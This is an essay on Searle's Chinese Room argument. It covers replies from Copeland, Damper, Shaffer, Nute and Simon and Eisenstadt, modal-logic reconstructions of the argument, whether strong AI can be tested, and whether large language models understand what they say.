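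Searle rejected the comparison for another reason, arguing that the theory of light describes physical causes and effects, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers except to bring about the next step of a running program. David Chalmers parodied this kind of reasoning in 1996 by arguing that following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake, because recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. A running program is a physical process, just as baking is. This is a good answer to the claim that programs are too abstract to cause anything, but it doesn't show that they cause understanding.

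The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They thought it used the wrong kind of computation, because the brain transforms patterns of activity across large networks of neurons rather than applying rules to symbols. Their example therefore defends the general idea that computation can produce understanding, but doesn't support Schank's program.

### From the operator to the system

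A test can also fail because it examines the wrong thing. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, argues that Searle draws a conclusion about a whole system from a premise about the man in the room, who is only part of it. Copeland compares this with inferring that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because its cleaner never has. The premise could be true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid. Copeland thinks that Schank's program in fact understands nothing, but he denies that Searle has shown this.

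In a 2002 chapter, Copeland made the same point with a clerk who has no taxable assets in Japan, although his organisation might have some. Robert Damper objects in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried* (2004) that company law creates such an organisation to act as a proxy for an individual, and that the Chinese room is nothing like this. But a single example with a true premise and a false conclusion shows that a form of argument is invalid, whatever the example is about. Damper's better objection is that the systems reply can also be put cautiously, as the claim that the system *could* understand. Copeland's criticism is then hardly a separate reply.

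Copeland objects to the version in which the operator memorises everything. As he did with the cricketer, he says that part of a person may be able to do what the person can't. He imagines researchers who kidnap a man and imprint on a small area of his brain a program that proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. Part of the man proves the formulas, while he watches them on a screen without understanding them.

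Searle might answer that the man can now prove the theorems, since part of him can. But the man would sincerely deny it, and if his denial isn't evidence, neither is the operator's denial that he understands Chinese. Searle can't accept that, because the operator's denial is his main evidence.

Copeland finds a similar problem in Searle's argument about connectionist networks. Searle reasoned that a man could simulate such a network one step at a time, and that if he understood no Chinese, neither would the network. Yet Searle often warned against confusing a simulation with the real thing, since a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. If a simulation can lack what the original has, its failure to understand isn't evidence that the original fails too. (This objection doesn't apply to the original room, where the man isn't simulating symbol manipulation but actually doing it.)

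Copeland's criticism doesn't depend on how conscious the operator is of the rules. It supports the verdict "untested" if the view is that something in the room understands, but it doesn't help someone who holds that the operator himself should understand.

### What has to be possible

Nobody has run the test. Searle needs only the claim that someone *could* run the program without understanding Chinese. In his 1980 reply to critics, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that running a program can't be what intentionality consists in, because an agent could run the program and still lack the right kind of intentionality.

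In 2006 Damper set out the argument in modal logic, using the philosopher Roy Sorensen's schema for thought experiments that aim to refute a theory. *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments* (Mulder and Muller, 2023) presents the schema as five statements. In these statements, □ means "necessarily", ◇ means "possibly", and A □→ B means "if A were the case, B would be the case".

1. S
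2. S → □I
3. (I ∧ C) □→ W
4. ¬◇W
5. ◇C

Here S is strong AI, and I is what strong AI implies about implementing the program for Chinese. C is the situation in which Searle works through the program by hand and answers like a native speaker. W is the result that he understands Chinese just from running the program. This restriction is needed because he could also learn Chinese by taking lessons. The five statements are supposed to be inconsistent, so at least one must be false, and Searle rejects the first.

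His critics can reject one of the other statements. Someone who thinks that nobody could carry out such a program by hand rejects statement 5. Hauser, who thinks the operator might understand Chinese unconsciously, rejects statement 4. A defender of the levels-of-involvement reply rejects statement 2 or statement 3, depending on what I means. If I means that *everyone* who implements the program understands Chinese, then Searle would understand it too. Statement 3 is then true, so the defender must reject statement 2 and deny that strong AI implies I. If I is only about people in whom the program is integrated, the defender can accept statement 2 but must reject statement 3, because working from a rule book doesn't integrate the program with Searle's mind.

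Mulder and Muller show that the five statements aren't strictly inconsistent. On the philosopher David Lewis's standard account, a statement about what would happen depends on possible worlds that are sufficiently similar to ours. If its "if" part isn't true in any of those worlds, the whole statement is automatically true. Statement 3 could be true for this reason, and then it wouldn't follow that W is possible. So Mulder and Muller add the premise that if I and C could both be the case, and W would be the case if they were, then W is possible. They find this premise plausible and can't imagine anyone defending strong AI by rejecting it.

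*A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (Shaffer, 2009) questions the step from the operator's ignorance to the conclusion that syntax isn't sufficient for meaning. Shaffer argues that this step has to hold in every possible world, and he describes one in which it fails. There, meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of symbols, as liquidity emerges from molecules in our world. If the operator's rules aren't rich enough, he understands no Chinese, but he would with richer rules. Shaffer thinks nothing in Searle's story rules out such a world, and adds that it may be the actual one.

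Searle could reply that the operator could run any program, including the richer one, and still not understand Chinese. That would be false in Shaffer's world. So they disagree about the second line of the three-line argument, that someone could run the program without coming to understand Chinese, and Shaffer's logic doesn't settle whether that line is true.

Whether Searle's case refutes strong AI depends on what "sufficient" means. Strong AI might be the claim that the right program guarantees understanding in every possible world. A single world in which someone runs the program without understanding would then refute it, even if things go differently in Shaffer's world. Alternatively, strong AI might be a claim about the actual laws of nature, like Maxwell's theory. Being able to imagine a world in which magnets never produce light, however fast they move, is no objection to Maxwell.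 To refute this version of strong AI, Searle would need a case that the actual laws allow, and imagination is a poor guide to what they allow.

Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replies that Shaffer has misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise and that Searle's argument doesn't contain the error. The scope of a word like "possible" is the part of a statement it applies to. "A program could run without producing understanding" is a much weaker claim than "no program could produce understanding". If Searle needs only the weaker claim, Shaffer's world doesn't contradict it. But the weaker claim refutes only the view that the program *guarantees* understanding.

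### Logical and empirical strong AI

Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt drew a related distinction in "A Chinese Room that Understands" (2002), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. They thought Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands. (A computer passes if people conversing with it in writing can't tell it from a human being.) But they thought his argument didn't affect "empirical strong AI", the thesis that someone can program a computer to satisfy the ordinary criteria of understanding convincingly.

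Simon and Eisenstadt compared the room to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to tap out the answers to sums but was responding to unconscious cues from his trainer. They thought that anyone who watched the operator closely could similarly expose the operator's lack of understanding, though they didn't explain how. They then examined three existing programs that they believed did understand. They argued that it is easier to establish that a machine understands than that a human does, because people can see exactly how a program works. They called the evidence for empirical strong AI overwhelming, so in their view the thesis had survived testing.

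But Searle could accept empirical strong AI without giving up his main claim. He agreed that machines can think and denied only that running a program is enough for thinking. Simon and Eisenstadt's programs learned the meanings of words partly through sensory input, which isn't part of any program. Their success would show that some computers understand, but not whether the program alone was responsible. The bolder claim in the levels-of-involvement reply is that the right program is enough when it is suitably integrated, whatever the system is made of. Evidence that some computer meets the ordinary criteria for understanding doesn't test that claim.

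Hauser also thinks Searle's argument fails as an objection to the claim that computers can think, or already do. He calls it an *ignoratio elenchi*, an argument that proves something other than the point in dispute. This criticism is fair to people who cite the Chinese room against thinking machines in general, but less fair to Searle, who said that his target was the program.

### Searle's demand for a testable thesis

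Some of Searle's critics suggested that even if programs aren't enough for understanding, engineers may eventually find another way to give computers whatever it requires. Searle called this the "many mansions" reply. He answered that it trivialises strong AI by abandoning the original, precise thesis he had attacked, which leaves him nothing to test.

He could make the same complaint about a defender who adds the integration requirement. But adding to a theory in response to a problem is sometimes good science. In the 1840s, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and observers used those calculations to find Neptune in 1846. The addition was good science because it gave astronomers a new way to test the theory.

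The levels-of-involvement reply is hard to test if it requires only that the rules become unconscious, because a defender could explain any operator's failure to understand by saying that the rules weren't unconscious enough. Integration is easier to check, because an observer can find out whether a Chinese note about a fire affects what the operator believes, remembers and does.

The prediction could then become true by definition. If a man reads the note, warns his colleagues in English and tells his wife about it that evening, hardly anyone would deny that he understood it. To avoid this, a defender has to describe integration without mentioning understanding. She could specify which symbols in the operator's brain the Chinese characters can change, then predict that he will be able to say what the note means.

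In principle, someone could test this prediction by implanting a chip in a man who knows no Chinese. The chip would run a program for Chinese without his noticing. A switch would determine whether the chip only moves his hand to write replies or also exchanges information with the parts of his brain used for memory, belief and speech. Neither the man nor the examiner would know how the switch was set. The examiner would show him notes in Chinese and ask him in English what they are about.

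| Theory | Switch off: the chip only moves his hand | Switch on: the chip connects with his memory, beliefs and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in whom the right program runs understands Chinese | He understands Chinese | He understands Chinese |
| The program must also be integrated with his mind | He doesn't understand Chinese | He understands Chinese |
| Searle's view | He doesn't understand Chinese | No firm prediction |

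Searle's view gives no firm prediction in the last column because he thought only experience could show what happens when chips replace parts of a brain. If the man did understand Chinese, Searle could attribute this to the rest of his brain, as he did with the woman whose neurons stimulate one another with a demon's help. That result would therefore give the narrower theory only modest support, but if the man did not understand Chinese, this would count heavily against the theory, as long as its defenders had agreed beforehand that the surgeons had connected the right program correctly. The theory is therefore testable, although nobody can yet carry out the experiment.

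With the switch on, the man could report the result himself in English, but with it off he could report only that his hand was moving. The Chinese replies might include claims of complete understanding, but they would come from the program whose understanding is in dispute. This makes it much harder to test whether a second mind understands Chinese. Kaernbach found no sign of hidden understanding in his reaction-time experiment, but his task was far too simple to produce a mind. Until someone thinks of better indirect evidence, this version of strong AI will remain close to untestable.

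Searle's own view has a similar problem. He connects understanding with consciousness, and many philosophers think they can conceive of zombies, creatures that behave exactly like people but have no conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if zombies are possible, then on Searle's account nobody could tell which English speakers really understood English. Natural selection couldn't favour understanding either, since predators and mates would respond to both kinds of speaker alike.

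*AI prediction case study 3* looks for a testable prediction in Searle's position. His argument sets no limit on what computers can do, so the prediction has to come from the intuitions behind it. Suppose one team tries to pass the Turing test with an ordinary computer and another with brain-like components. If only brain-like components can produce understanding, and understanding is harder to fake than to have, the second team is more likely to succeed. A commenter on the post objected that this stretches the argument beyond its scope and that the argument leads to no falsifiable prediction. The commenter is right about the argument itself, since Searle never claimed that understanding was hard to fake.

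### Programs that converse

Since 2022, programs based on large language models have held fluent conversations on almost any subject while running on ordinary computer chips. This casts some doubt on the prediction about the two teams, but it doesn't contradict Searle, who assumed from the start that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. It does weaken Damper's 2001 objection that the thought experiment was useless because a program that could pass the Turing test amounted to science fiction. In a 2004 article, he also complained that Searle gave no details of how the program worked, such as how it used knowledge of the world or remembered an earlier question, so readers supplied their own and ended up arguing about different programs. An operator could now follow a specific program by multiplying and adding enormous lists of numbers. He would still have no idea what the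 conversation was about, as both Searle and the defender of integration would expect.

People who accept that these programs converse well still disagree about whether they understand. In 2023 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that they understand some of what they say as people understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions but without deeply grasping why the equations are as they are. Schank, whose program was Searle's original example, said in 2015 that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if programs come to use language as well as people do in every context, any "real" understanding they still lack would be undetectable and irrelevant to what people use language for. That is a reason to doubt whether Searle's notion of understanding is useful, but it doesn't show that running the program produces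 understanding in his sense. Fluent conversation also doesn't test the narrower theory, which is about whether the program's results reach a person's own beliefs.
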